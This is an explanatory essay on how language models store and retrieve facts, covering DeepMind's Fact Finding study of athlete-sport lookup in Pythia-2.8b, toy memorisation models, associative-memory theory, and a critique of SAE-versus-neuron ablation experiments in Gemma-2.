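Experiments on knowledge neurons and causal tracing point to places where a model retrieves a fact, but they don't explain how the weights there turn a name into an attribute. Such an explanation would show whether a lookup works through features, through neurons, or in some way that neither term describes. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to provide one in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023. They studied one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and analyzed it at the level of single neurons. They judged that they had mostly failed, and argued that such a lookup may contain no meaningful steps to find.

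### Isolating the lookup

The researchers used Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could do the task for many athletes. In each prompt, they stated that Tiger Woods plays golf and then asked for another athlete's sport. From a Wikidata list, they kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so the list may include some lucky guesses, but the threshold should have removed most of them.

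Working backwards from the answer, Google DeepMind's researchers found a few attention heads that read the sport from the last token of the athlete's name. The most important was head 20 of layer 16 (layers are numbered from 0). They combined this head's weights with the model's output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" into a three-output linear classifier. Replacing everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with this classifier reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. This is stronger evidence that the sport is represented as a direction in the residual stream than an ordinary linear probe would give, because the classifier is built from the weights of a head that the model uses.

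The same classifier, applied to earlier layers, was right about 90% of the time by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. The text before the name made little difference, so the model seems to look up the sport whenever it processes the name, even when the text isn't about sport. Attention from layer 2 onwards also contributed little. With both the earlier text and this attention removed, the classifier was still right 85% of the time at layer 6.

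The remaining mechanism has two parts. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token, and MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the athlete's sport. For two-token names, the researchers simplified the first part to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The resulting model recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. The researchers aimed to explain what the roughly 50,000 neurons in its five MLP layers do.

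### Two hypotheses

A sum of name vectors is an awkward starting point. Any linear function f of such sums satisfies

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

because the same four name vectors appear on both sides. If a linear score for basketball is above some threshold for the two real players, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of the invented ones. To treat a full name differently from its parts, the network has to use its nonlinear neurons to compute something like a logical AND of "the first name is Michael" and "the surname is Jordan".

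Google DeepMind's researchers considered two ways of doing this. In the simpler one, *single-step detokenisation*, each neuron computes the AND directly from the name. For example, the neuron

ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 otherwise, is active only when both are present. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that can do much the same. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so each neuron would serve many athletes and each athlete would activate many neurons. A neuron that serves Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but different neurons would make different mistakes, and only the right answer would add up across all of them. On this hypothesis neurons are the units of the computation, although each one stands for a list of athletes with nothing obvious in common.

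The other hypothesis, *hash and lookup*, has two stages. The early layers scramble each name into a vector nearly at right angles to the vectors of all other names, including those that share a token. The researchers call this a hash, after functions that turn similar inputs into unrelated-looking outputs. The later layers then match hashed names to attributes. Because the hashes of "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Jordan" barely overlap, a single neuron can respond to every basketball player without responding to invented names. Another could respond to everyone who plays for a team in Chicago. Units with a general meaning could therefore exist in the second stage but not in the first, which would contain only scrambled names.

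### Tests of single-step detokenisation

If every neuron works directly from the name, the five MLP layers should not depend on one another's output. To test this, Google DeepMind's researchers took pairs of layers and replaced the earlier layer's input to the later one with its average, while leaving the earlier layer's contribution to the classifier intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially for connections that start at layer 2. By itself, this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because layer 2 might, for example, double the surname vector for every name. Later layers would then malfunction without the doubling, even though no real intermediate result had passed between them.

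The hypothesis also predicts that a neuron that detects "Michael Jordan" will matter about equally for every fact about him, because it detects him regardless of which fact the model needs. The researchers found nine facts about Jordan that the model knew, set each neuron in layers 2 to 6, one at a time, to its average activation, and recorded the change in the log probability of each answer. For nearly every pair of facts, the neurons' effects on the two answers were very weakly correlated. The one moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

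This result comes from one athlete, and ablating neurons one at a time can mislead if other neurons compensate. But it is evidence against the idea that a fixed group of neurons supplies all the model's knowledge about Jordan. It also fits poorly with a simple feature-level account in which all nine facts depend on one "Michael Jordan" feature. The neurons that build such a feature should affect all nine facts similarly, unless their effects are small compared with those of the neurons that read it.

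A further test asked which neurons compute the AND. The researchers defined a quantity called non-linear excess, which for Michael Jordan is

excess = E(Michael, Jordan) − E(other, Jordan) − E(Michael, other) + E(other, other)

where E is the average activation over names of that kind. A neuron that responds linearly to the two names has an excess of 0, an AND has 1, and an OR has −1. The example neuron above shows how to tell where the AND arises. Before the ReLU, its values for Michael Jordan, Keith Jordan, Michael Smith and Keith Smith are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which gives an excess of 0. After the ReLU they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the excess is 1, so this neuron has computed the AND itself. If the excess is already present before the nonlinearity, some earlier neuron must have computed it.

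For each athlete, the researchers added up the excess that neurons created in this way, weighted by each neuron's direct effect on head 20 of layer 16, and compared the total with all the excess reaching the classifier through that head. The median share was about 23%, so most of the AND reached the output through intermediate steps, contrary to the single-step hypothesis. The calculation involved several subjective choices, such as which neurons to leave out, but the researchers say the result held when they varied them. They rejected the hypothesis based on all three tests.

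### The baseball neuron

Most of the lookup was spread over many neurons, but one neuron had a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 of layer 5 was systematically more active on baseball players than on other athletes. As a detector of baseball players it had a ROC AUC of 89.3%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen baseball player activates it more than a randomly chosen athlete from another sport, compared with 50% by chance.

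The neuron also affected the model's answers. When Google DeepMind's researchers replaced its activation with the average value, the loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85% to about 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, or a probability of about 57%. Even then, the model usually identified the sport. The size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement value, since zero increased the loss more than three times as much as the average did.

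In part, the neuron amplifies a baseball signal that earlier layers produced. Its input weights are somewhat aligned with its own output weights (cosine similarity 0.456) and with the directions that promote baseball through head 20. But removing those directions from its input only lowered its AUC from 88.7% to 83%, so it also picks up information about baseball players that is not yet represented along those directions.

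The neuron is probably not monosemantic on ordinary text, though the researchers did not study this in detail. In news articles it responded to baseball-like passages and to some other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". A neuron can look like a clean "plays baseball" feature on 1,500 names and still respond to other things elsewhere. The same could be true of a learned feature checked only on prompts about athletes.

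### Tests of hash and lookup

If the early layers only scramble names, a probe trained to predict sport from their output for some athletes should fail on others until the lookup stage begins, when its accuracy should jump. Google DeepMind's researchers trained probes after each layer on 80% of the athletes and tested them on the remaining 20%. Accuracy started at about 50% on the summed name vectors, where chance was 33%, and rose fairly smoothly, though with a marked increase between layers 4 and 5, partly because of the baseball neuron. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for unknown combinations of the same names, which a pure hash would not do.

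Another experiment gave the hypothesis some support by measuring how far each MLP layer departs from the equation for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The researchers averaged a layer's outputs for two real names, then for the same names with the surnames swapped, and measured the distance between the two averages. They divided this by the distance between the real names' average and the average for two unrelated unknown names. A linear layer would score 0, and a layer for which the swapped names are no closer than any others would score about 1. The trained layers mostly scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 after the researchers shuffled their weights. Training had evidently made the layers better at separating names that share tokens. Hashing requires this separation, but the result doesn't show that the early layers do nothing else.

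One result that first seemed to favour the hypothesis turned out to be ambiguous. If the baseball neuron looks up individual players, it should respond to information peculiar to each of them. The researchers removed the component of each athlete's state that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' states, and the neuron still had an AUC of about 60%. But this could also happen if every baseball player's state were a shared baseball direction plus noise. The space spanned by a finite number of noisy states may not contain the shared direction exactly, so some of the shared signal can survive the removal.

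The tests rule out the strict version of hash and lookup. The results fit a looser version, in which the early layers mainly hash but also start to build up a representation of the sport. However, the researchers found this version extremely hard to falsify.

### Why a lookup may have no meaningful steps

In the fourth post of the series, Google DeepMind's researchers argue that the difficulty lies in the task. They distinguish two kinds of feature, or property of the input. A *macrofeature* is general and could help with new cases, such as an edge in an image. A *microfeature* is specific to one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". In pure memorisation, knowing the answers for some examples doesn't help with the others, beyond showing how common each answer is. For instance, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does little to help work out Donovan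 Mitchell's team.

It follows that a pure memorisation task has no relevant macrofeatures, because a model could use any such feature to make better guesses about new examples. The intermediate states of a network that performs the task can therefore represent only two kinds of thing. They may represent irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "the first name is George", which the residual stream carries along but which don't determine the sport. Or they may represent arbitrary combinations of microfeatures, for example

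3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

Every neuron can be described exactly as a table that assigns a number, its activation, to each athlete's name. The output of a layer is a sum of such tables, and training has produced tables whose sum favours the right sport for each athlete. The researchers contend that no better description exists for pure memorisation. If so, analysing the network as a circuit of meaningful steps would be impossible, except in the trivial sense of writing out the whole table.

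If this is right, switching from neurons to SAE features doesn't help. A feature's activation is also a function of the name, so over the same athletes it is a table too. That table may be shorter to write down, with non-zero entries for fewer athletes, but nothing about those athletes would explain why they belong together.

The argument depends on the absence of macrofeatures, not on whether one can write out the table. One can also write out a table for a network that recognises images, as long as the set of images is finite. A list of images would then describe a vertical-edge neuron with perfect accuracy, but "detects vertical edges" is shorter and applies to new images. The question is therefore how closely factual recall resembles pure memorisation.

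### Where features can still appear

The researchers' definition of a macrofeature excludes the answer itself. "Plays basketball" is general and highly relevant, but it isn't available to the network until the lookup has produced it. A lookup spread over five layers does, however, produce partial answers along the way. The smooth rise in probe accuracy shows that the representation of the sport strengthens gradually, and the baseball neuron both reads and amplifies a partial answer. These intermediate states represent the output, so finding a weak "plays baseball" feature after layer 4 would show that the lookup is under way without explaining how the model gets from "George Brett" to baseball.

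The answer is easy to find by the end of the lookup. The researchers describe early MLP layers as producing a *multi-token embedding*, a vector for a whole name that works like the vector a model stores for a single token. Different directions in this vector carry different attributes of the entity, such as the sport, and later attention heads read them out. The best evidence is the classifier built from head 20's weights and the finding that the name alone is enough to produce the sport. The directions could be good features even if the vector comes from an opaque table, as token embeddings do. The researchers therefore recommend studying how models represent and use looked-up attributes, and treating the lookup itself as a black box. Their detailed evidence covers one attribute with three values, so the recommendation extrapolates to other facts.

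Whether a feature is specific or general also depends on which inputs we consider. In a list with one question per athlete, "is Michael Jordan" applies to a single example. In ordinary text it applies to every sentence about Jordan and helps predict his team, his number of championships and much else. A feature for an entity, which SAEs sometimes find, could therefore be a useful intermediate step even if the link from the entity to each attribute is arbitrary. The argument against meaningful intermediate steps is strongest for tasks where each entity has a single fact, or for random strings that a model has learned to recite.

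Many facts can be partly predicted from what Google DeepMind's researchers call *rules of thumb*. Most English nouns form the plural with "s", so a model has to memorise only the exceptions, such as "children". Similarly, a name may indicate where an athlete's family comes from, and some surnames are strongly associated with one famous player. A linear probe on the summed name vectors was 50% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing, which gives a rough idea of how much such clues help in the sports task. The probe could miss rules that depend on both names together, so name-based rules might do better than 50%. But the full lookup was right for 86% of the athletes, and the researchers think such rules couldn't explain accuracy close to that.

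A model can also infer one fact from another. Once it has retrieved "Chicago Bulls", it can infer "basketball" without storing the sport separately for each player. Memorising two attributes correlated in this way takes less capacity than memorising each alone, and a feature for the first attribute would then be a step in computing the second. Individual neurons' effects on the nine facts about Jordan have low correlations, which gives little sign of such sharing, but it could still occur in directions that many neurons produce together.

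### Toy models of memorisation

Researchers can study pure memorisation in small networks trained on data they have generated themselves, where they know that no hidden rule exists. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a network to compress inputs with 10,000 possible features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

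Each feature was absent from an input with probability 0.999. When the training set was small, the directions for individual features, which are the columns of W, formed no clear pattern, but the hidden vectors h of the training examples were evenly spaced, like the corners of a regular polygon. The network had given each example its own direction, which Henighan and colleagues call a data point feature. With a large training set, the network instead represented five of the general features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. At intermediate sizes, neither description fit well, and performance on new inputs got worse before it improved.

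Data point features are the microfeatures of the *Fact Finding* argument, in a network where they are visible. They show that a memorising network can have a tidy structure when described in the right unit, even if that structure is just a list of examples.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the results, also tested what happens when some examples recur. In a set of 30,000 examples where one appeared five times, the network gave that example a direction alongside four general features. Jermyn explained this with a rough calculation. Suppose there are T examples and n features, each present with probability p and contributing an amount A to the loss. Learning one feature saves about ATp, because it helps with every example that contains the feature. An example contains about np features, so memorising one that appears R times saves about RAnp. Memorising is worth more when

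R > T/n

up to a constant factor. Jermyn's experiments were noisy but agreed with this at larger values of T/n. Text used to train language models likewise repeats well-known facts many times and mixes them with material that follows general rules, so one would expect both kinds of feature side by side. The comparison is loose, though, since these networks reconstruct their own inputs and don't look up arbitrary answers.

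*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* studies a task closer to the sports lookup, in which a network receives a first name and a surname and outputs whether together they name one of eight famous athletes. Its first solution, written by hand, uses six neurons. Each athlete has a unique three-digit binary number, and each neuron covers the four athletes whose numbers have a particular digit in a particular place. A neuron is active only if both names belong to athletes it covers. A real athlete's first name and surname share all three digits, so they activate three neurons. Mismatched names activate at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 active neurons separates the two cases. The same scheme needs 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

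No neuron in this network has a meaning in terms of the athletes, because the numbering is arbitrary, but the method is completely understandable. This weakens the practical conclusion of the *Fact Finding* argument, though not its logic. People may be able to describe how a lookup is organised even if none of its steps correspond to general properties of its inputs. Google DeepMind's researchers allow for this, suggesting for example that each neuron might act as a weak classifier whose errors are unrelated to those of the others. They doubt that such a description would be very useful without meaningful intermediate states, and they know of no efficient way to search for the right one.

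*Two Handcrafted Models* reports that a network with six neurons, trained on the same task, mixed this method with an unexpected one. In the second method, each first name has a score and the matching surname has the opposite score, so real pairs add up to zero. For instance, "Babe" has +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" has +2 and "Manning" −2. If the sum s is not zero, one of two neurons, ReLU(s) or ReLU(−s), activates, which counts against the name. These two neurons can recognise any number of athletes as long as no name occurs in two pairs.

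In the second method, all famous names produce the same state, so neither a neuron nor a dictionary feature could recover from it which athlete the network has recognised. A language model that has to retrieve a sport, a team and a birthplace from the same name must keep the identity, so the first method is the more plausible model of factual recall. Whether a lookup contains features for entities may therefore depend on how the rest of the network uses its output.

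### Associative memories

The MLP that Garcia and colleagues constructed by formula, in which every neuron helps store every fact, is one of a family of designs called associative memories. In the simplest, a single matrix holds every pair of key and value as a sum of products:

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

If the keys have length 1, multiplying W by one of them returns the right value plus interference from the other facts:

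Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨kᵢ, kⱼ⟩vᵢ

Keys exactly at right angles would remove the interference but limit the memory to d facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti show in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random keys, the d² entries of W can store a number of facts F proportional to d², apart from logarithmic factors, provided that each fact has a different value.

For an MLP with m neurons, they prove that suitable weights exist when m × d is at least F times a power of log F. As in Garcia and colleagues' MLP, the input weights are random and the output weights combine all the facts. The layer then behaves approximately like

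MLP(k) ≈ Σᵢ vᵢ⟨kᵢ, k⟩ᵖ

for some whole number p. Raising the overlaps to a power suppresses interference. If two keys overlap by 0.1, the unwanted contribution shrinks to 0.001 when p is 3, while the contribution of the matching key stays at 1. The nonlinear neurons thus have an effect similar to the hashing in *Fact Finding*, because they make similar names look less alike. In the basic version of the construction, the output vector of neuron r is

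bᵣ = (1/m) Σᵢ vᵢ g(⟨aᵣ, kᵢ⟩)

where aᵣ is its random input vector and g is a fixed polynomial. This is the lookup-table picture of a neuron, written as a formula.

Nichani and colleagues extend the result to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP, which has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. Perfect accuracy is possible if the number of parameters in either the MLP or the attention layer is roughly proportional to the number of facts, and attention is large enough to pick out the subject and relation. The capacity of a transformer therefore doesn't determine where it stores its facts, which is consistent with the differences found between model families. In a simplified version of the model, training passed through a stage in which the answer depended only on the relation, before the model learned the individual facts. When asked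 for a country's capital, for example, the model at that stage would predict plausible capitals regardless of the country.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but a trained network might use different ones. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) partly addresses this by studying a one-layer transformer trained with gradient descent. The trained model reached the optimal capacity in part of the range examined, but this doesn't show that it has the same internal structure as the constructed models.

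A theorem by Garcia and colleagues might seem to settle the matter, since it rewrites any MLP as an associative memory. If xᵢ are F stored inputs and yᵢ are the layer's outputs for them, then for every input z

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z)

where K measures the similarity of two inputs from the activity they produce in the neurons, after correcting for correlations between neurons. The only condition is that the stored inputs produce enough variety in the neurons' activity for this correction to exist. But the same formula applies to an MLP that has learned a general rule. As with the tables of neuron activations, the fact that a description in terms of stored examples is available doesn't show that the network has merely memorised them.

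Unlike the earlier theory, the paper also requires the right value to win by a clear margin, because attention in a transformer delivers a slightly noisy key to the MLP. When Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer, the MLPs stored all the facts correctly before the transformer could use them reliably. Accuracy caught up only once the right value led by a clear margin. An analysis that feeds a lookup clean inputs could therefore miss part of what its weights do.

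### Writing the weights by hand

Dugan and colleagues argue that building networks with known mechanisms can reveal principles that are hard to extract from trained weights. Building such networks also tests understanding, because someone who knows how trained networks store facts should be able to write equally efficient weights without training. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes one attempt. Its author trained a small network to memorise a table of random bits and found that the solution was spread fairly evenly over all the neurons. The trained network stored about 2 bits per parameter and the author's best hand-designed network stored 1.58, so some of what the trained network did remained unexplained.

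A recent challenge on the Alignment Forum turns this test into a public competition. Each fact pairs two input tokens with a random label, so a network can only memorise the facts. Contestants write the weights for a small network of ReLU neurons without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser, and try to store as many facts as a trained network of the same size.

The organisers' own entry assigns each label a group of neurons and chooses the input weights so that the whole group is inactive for every fact with that label. For other facts, at least one neuron in the group is usually active and counts against the label. With 90% accuracy required, the design's capacity grew with network size almost as fast as that of trained networks, but it held about 9.7 times fewer facts. Training the output weights while keeping the handwritten input weights reduced the gap to a factor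 of about 3.5.

AI agents working on the challenge have since found handwritten solutions that store about as many facts as trained networks do, but these may still use a different mechanism. Trained networks seem to mark a label by which neurons are active, whereas the organisers' entry marks it by which are inactive, so ablating a neuron would affect the two quite differently. The organisers have therefore asked the agents to look for solutions whose weights and activity patterns also resemble those of trained networks.

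### Features and the steps of a computation

Even if a network computes with meaningful variables, the features in a dictionary may not match them. Suppose a layer uses two facts about a city, whether it is in Europe and whether it is a port, and represents them by perpendicular directions a and b, each of length 1. The state for a European port is a + b. A dictionary could contain both a and b or a single "European port" direction. As in the earlier two-neuron example, the sparsity penalty favours the combined direction, which needs 1.41 units of activation, while a and b together need 2. If the states of individual cities also differ in other ways, a larger dictionary might have a feature for each city.

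All three dictionaries could reproduce the layer's states accurately. The first lists the variables in the computation, the second divides the inputs into cases, and the third lists examples. The results on athletes' names suggest another way combined features can arise. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that MLP layers break up additive structure, so a layer that receives "this is a mathematical text" and "this token is *the*" will tend to represent the combination as well, even if nothing later in the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues found SAE features of this type.

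Features that describe cases or examples can still be useful. If a model treats all European ports alike, someone can check its behaviour on a few of them instead of all. For a fact that the model has simply memorised, a feature for that fact may be the most informative description. But such features are poor evidence about the steps a model takes to reach its answer, and ablation may not distinguish them from the variables used in those steps. Removing the "European port" feature from the state a + b has the same effect as removing both variables. Changing only the continent is more revealing, because with separate variables the experimenter alters the amount of a and leaves b alone, while with combined features they have to switch off "European port" and switch on a different feature, such as "Asian port".

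## Ablation: switching off the features and neurons that respond to a fact

An ablation shows how much an answer depends on a given unit, but not how the network organises the computation. Chen and colleagues' *The Knowledge Microscope* uses ablation to make the most direct case for features over neurons. Switching off features lowered the probability of a factual answer about twice as much as switching off neurons. But the features and neurons also differed in where they were in the model, how the researchers selected them, and how they switched them off.

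### The comparison

Chen and colleagues took their facts from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "Heaton Park is located in ___". It covers 38 relations, most of them with several wordings. They studied Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and say they took their SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of both models. They compared MLP neurons with features from three sites: the residual stream after a layer's attention part (post-attention), the MLP's activations, and the residual stream after the MLP has added its output (post-MLP).

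For each fact, they selected every feature whose activation exceeded 30% of the highest feature activation in any layer. For neurons, they computed attribution scores with integrated gradients, as in the original work on knowledge neurons, and applied a similar threshold. They then set the selected units to zero and measured

relative drop = (P_before − P_after) / P_before

where P is the probability of the right answer. A drop of 0.85 means that the model kept only 15% of the original probability.

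They also gave each unit an interpretability score. They took the three of 20 factual prompts that most activated the unit and had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, interpret them. gpt-4o-mini then predicted the unit's activation on six new prompts, three that activated it strongly and three chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

| Units | Drop, 2B | Drop, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
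|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-MLP features | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| MLP features | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Post-attention features | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| MLP neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Post-MLP features had about 1.9 times the effect of neurons in both models, and their interpretability scores were about four times as high. Because the thresholds can select different numbers of features and neurons, Chen and colleagues also removed units one by one, starting with the most active, on random samples of 300 facts. Removing a single post-MLP feature caused a drop of about 0.6, three times the drop from removing a single neuron.

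Whether directions do better than neurons depends on how the directions are chosen. Two of the baselines are principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose amounts in the activations are statistically independent. In the MLPs of the 2B model, ablating PCA directions caused a drop of 0.45, the same as ablating neurons. The drop was 0.58 for ICA directions, 0.73 for SAE features and 0.05 for random directions.

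Sparsity partly explains the interpretability result. A sparse feature is usually at zero on a random prompt, so the predictor mostly has to tell strong activation from none, whereas for a neuron that is somewhat active on most prompts, it has to predict how active the neuron is. Every prompt also states a fact, so a unit can score well and still respond to unrelated things in ordinary text, as the baseball neuron in Pythia did. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* used other tests and found a much smaller gap between features and neurons.

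### Different places in the model

The main figure compares features of the residual stream, to which every earlier layer contributes, with neurons inside single MLP layers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope* that replacing the whole stream with its average does far more damage than replacing one layer's output, which is usually a small fraction of the stream. A post-MLP feature could therefore have a larger effect than a neuron because it is in the residual stream.

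Comparing MLP features with MLP neurons is fairer because both are in the same part of the model. The drop is 0.73 for features and 0.45 for neurons in the 2B model, and 0.78 and 0.43 in the 9B model, so features still have 1.6 to 1.8 times the effect. The gap in interpretability is about as large as before. The difference in location therefore explains some of the features' advantage in the ablations, but less than a third of it.

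The post-attention features complicate this. If they were also in the residual stream, ablating them should have a large effect, but in the 2B model it had slightly less effect than ablating neurons. Gemma Scope's documentation suggests that they may not be in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads, the MLP's output after normalisation, and the residual stream after the MLP, but not on the residual stream after attention or the MLP's hidden vector, where the neurons are.

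The dictionary sizes don't match either. Chen and colleagues give sizes in multiples of the number of neurons per layer, and their main experiments use four times that number, which is 36,864 features for the 2B model and 57,344 for the 9B model. Gemma Scope's sizes are all powers of two. For the 2B model, Gemma Scope has dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 features at every layer. The closest size to 36,864 is 32,768, which exists only for the residual stream at layer 12.

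*The Knowledge Microscope* also lists settings for training SAEs, including a batch size of 256 and a sigmoid activation function, whereas Gemma Scope used a batch size of 4,096 and JumpReLU, a version of ReLU with a learned threshold. The researchers may therefore have trained some of the SAEs themselves.

If the MLP features came from Gemma Scope, they describe the layer's output, while neurons are entries in its hidden vector, so even the fairer comparison is between units at slightly different places in the model. If the researchers instead trained SAEs on the hidden vector, the features and neurons are at the same place, but Gemma Scope's published measurements of reconstruction quality don't apply.

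Single neurons may also be too weak a baseline for judging features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) uses a form of matrix factorisation to build features directly from groups of MLP neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features outperformed SAE features at steering (changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations). Steering differs from ablation, and the tests were not specifically about facts, but the result suggests that some of the advantage of features over single neurons comes from combining neurons, which doesn't require an SAE.

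### Reconstruction error

Setting a neuron to zero changes only that neuron at the point of intervention. Setting an SAE feature to zero can change more, because an SAE reproduces an activation h only up to an error e:

h = Df + b + e

Here Df + b is the SAE's reconstruction, including its offset b. Removing feature i should subtract fᵢdᵢ, its activation times its direction. In Appendix C.1, Chen and colleagues instead rebuild the activation from the remaining features and insert the result h′ into the model. With the standard decoder, the total change is

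h′ − h = −fᵢdᵢ − e

They then compare the answer's probability under h′ with its probability under the original h. The measured drop therefore includes the uncorrected effect of losing e.

The formula in the appendix may introduce a further error, because it leaves out the offset and uses the transpose of the encoder as the decoder. In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder but let the two diverge during training. Another appendix of *The Knowledge Microscope* gives the standard formula, with a separate decoder and an offset, so the shorter version may just be loose notation.

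Reconstruction at a single layer can have only a small effect on the model's predictions. *Neuronpedia's gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about one Gemma Scope dictionary, reports a loss on ordinary text of 3.05 with the reconstruction and 2.94 without it. The typical probability of the right token therefore falls by about 10%. That is far less than the drop of 0.6 from removing one post-MLP feature, so an error of this size couldn't explain most of that result.

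The added loss matters more when the selected features come from several layers. If ten layers each added the same loss, the typical probability would fall by two thirds before the experimenter removed any feature. Losses don't necessarily add up this way, and answers to factual prompts may be more or less sensitive than ordinary text, but the calculation shows why a baseline is necessary.

The random directions form a complete perpendicular set, which reproduces any activation exactly, so ablating them introduces no reconstruction error. We can therefore learn little from their drop of 0.05 about how much of the SAE's drop of 0.73 comes from its reconstruction error, e.

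*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) identifies this confound and avoids it in two ways. One is to insert a reconstruction into both runs and remove the feature from only the second. The other is to add e back after removing the feature, which is the same as subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the original activation. In both cases, the activations in the two runs differ only by fᵢdᵢ. Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with either method would show how much of the effect comes from the features themselves.

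### Selection and the size of the change

Attribution, the rule for selecting neurons, estimates a neuron's effect on the right answer, while activation, the rule for selecting features, measures only how strongly a feature responds. This difference should favour neurons in the main comparison, so it can't easily explain why features had the larger effect.

But the most active features are also the ones whose removal changes the model's state the most. In Gemma Scope, every feature direction has length 1, so subtracting a feature moves the state by a distance equal to the feature's activation. The most active feature may concern the fact, or it may be one the model needs for many kinds of text. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the same ablations damaged answers about unrelated facts. They measured such side effects only for FeatureEdit, their method of erasing facts from the weights.

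Removing equal numbers of features and neurons doesn't make the comparison equal, because one MLP feature is a pattern that may involve thousands of neurons, and removing it can change all of their contributions at once. If the model stores a fact in such a pattern, removing one feature should have more effect than removing one neuron. That result would show that the fact isn't confined to a single neuron, but not that the feature describes the pattern better than a list of neurons would.

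The threshold for features is also the same for every layer, although Lieberum and colleagues note that raw activations can differ in size by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They normalised the activations for training but then converted the SAEs back to the original scale. Most of the selected features may therefore come from the layers with the largest activations.

A stricter control is to remove other features that are equally active. Hoang and colleagues did this in Gemma-2 2B, on tasks where the model must copy a sequence or apply a rule given in the prompt. They found sets of features that were active on nearly all examples of a task. For each set, they ran 20 comparison ablations, each removing the same number of other features, matched for how often and how strongly they activate.

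In a task where the model learns labels for groups of words, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched features left it at 93.6% on average. The difference was much smaller in a copying task with another type of SAE, where accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing the matched ones. These tasks depend on information in the prompt, so the results don't show how features affect stored facts, but removing matched features would also work as a control in tests of stored facts.

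### Relations and single facts

A feature can strongly affect an answer without being specific to a fact, so Chen and colleagues tested monosemanticity separately, using five relations: positions people hold, record labels, official languages, employers and locations. They recorded the activations of the post-MLP features and the neurons associated with facts from these relations on sets of 2,591 facts. Across the sets, the proportion of facts from the five relations rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

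The features were largely inactive when 0% of the facts were relevant, and their average activation rose with that percentage. The neurons were already active at 0%, and their average activation changed little between 60% and 100%. The researchers concluded that features correspond more specifically to facts than neurons do.

The mixed sets add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose a group of units has average activation m₁ on the relevant facts and m₀ on the others. For a random mixture with a proportion p of relevant facts, the expected average is

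p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

This is a straight line, so the two ends determine the average for every mixture in between. The neurons' flat stretch between 60% and 100% doesn't fit such a line and may reflect which facts or activations went into the calculation.

The neurons also distinguished the two ends clearly, though features separated them better. The effect sizes, measured as the difference between the averages in standard deviations, were all extremely large: 6.9 for neurons and 11.4 for features in the 2B model, and 5.0 and 12.2 in the 9B model.

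More importantly, the test groups facts by relation. Chen and colleagues grouped them this way because each fact activates only a few features, so the features for two facts could differ by chance. But prompts for the same relation share wording and a type of answer. A feature that responds to the phrase "is represented by music label" would pass the test without containing any information about a particular musician. A feature that promotes all record labels would also pass, like the MLPs in Pythia that promote many countries regardless of the subject.

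Testing whether a feature represents a single fact would require prompts that share a relation and wording but have different subjects. If a feature represents the fact that Heaton Park is in Manchester, it should stay inactive for parks in other cities. If it also activates for other places in Manchester, it represents the answer, Manchester, which many facts share.

### Causal necessity under better controls

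Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, avoided the reconstruction problem by subtracting each feature's contribution directly from the residual stream. They studied features that respond to one word or token and its variants, because this makes it clear which output to check. They measured how much removing a feature changed the logit of its token, and compared this with the effect of removing a random feature with similar average activation.

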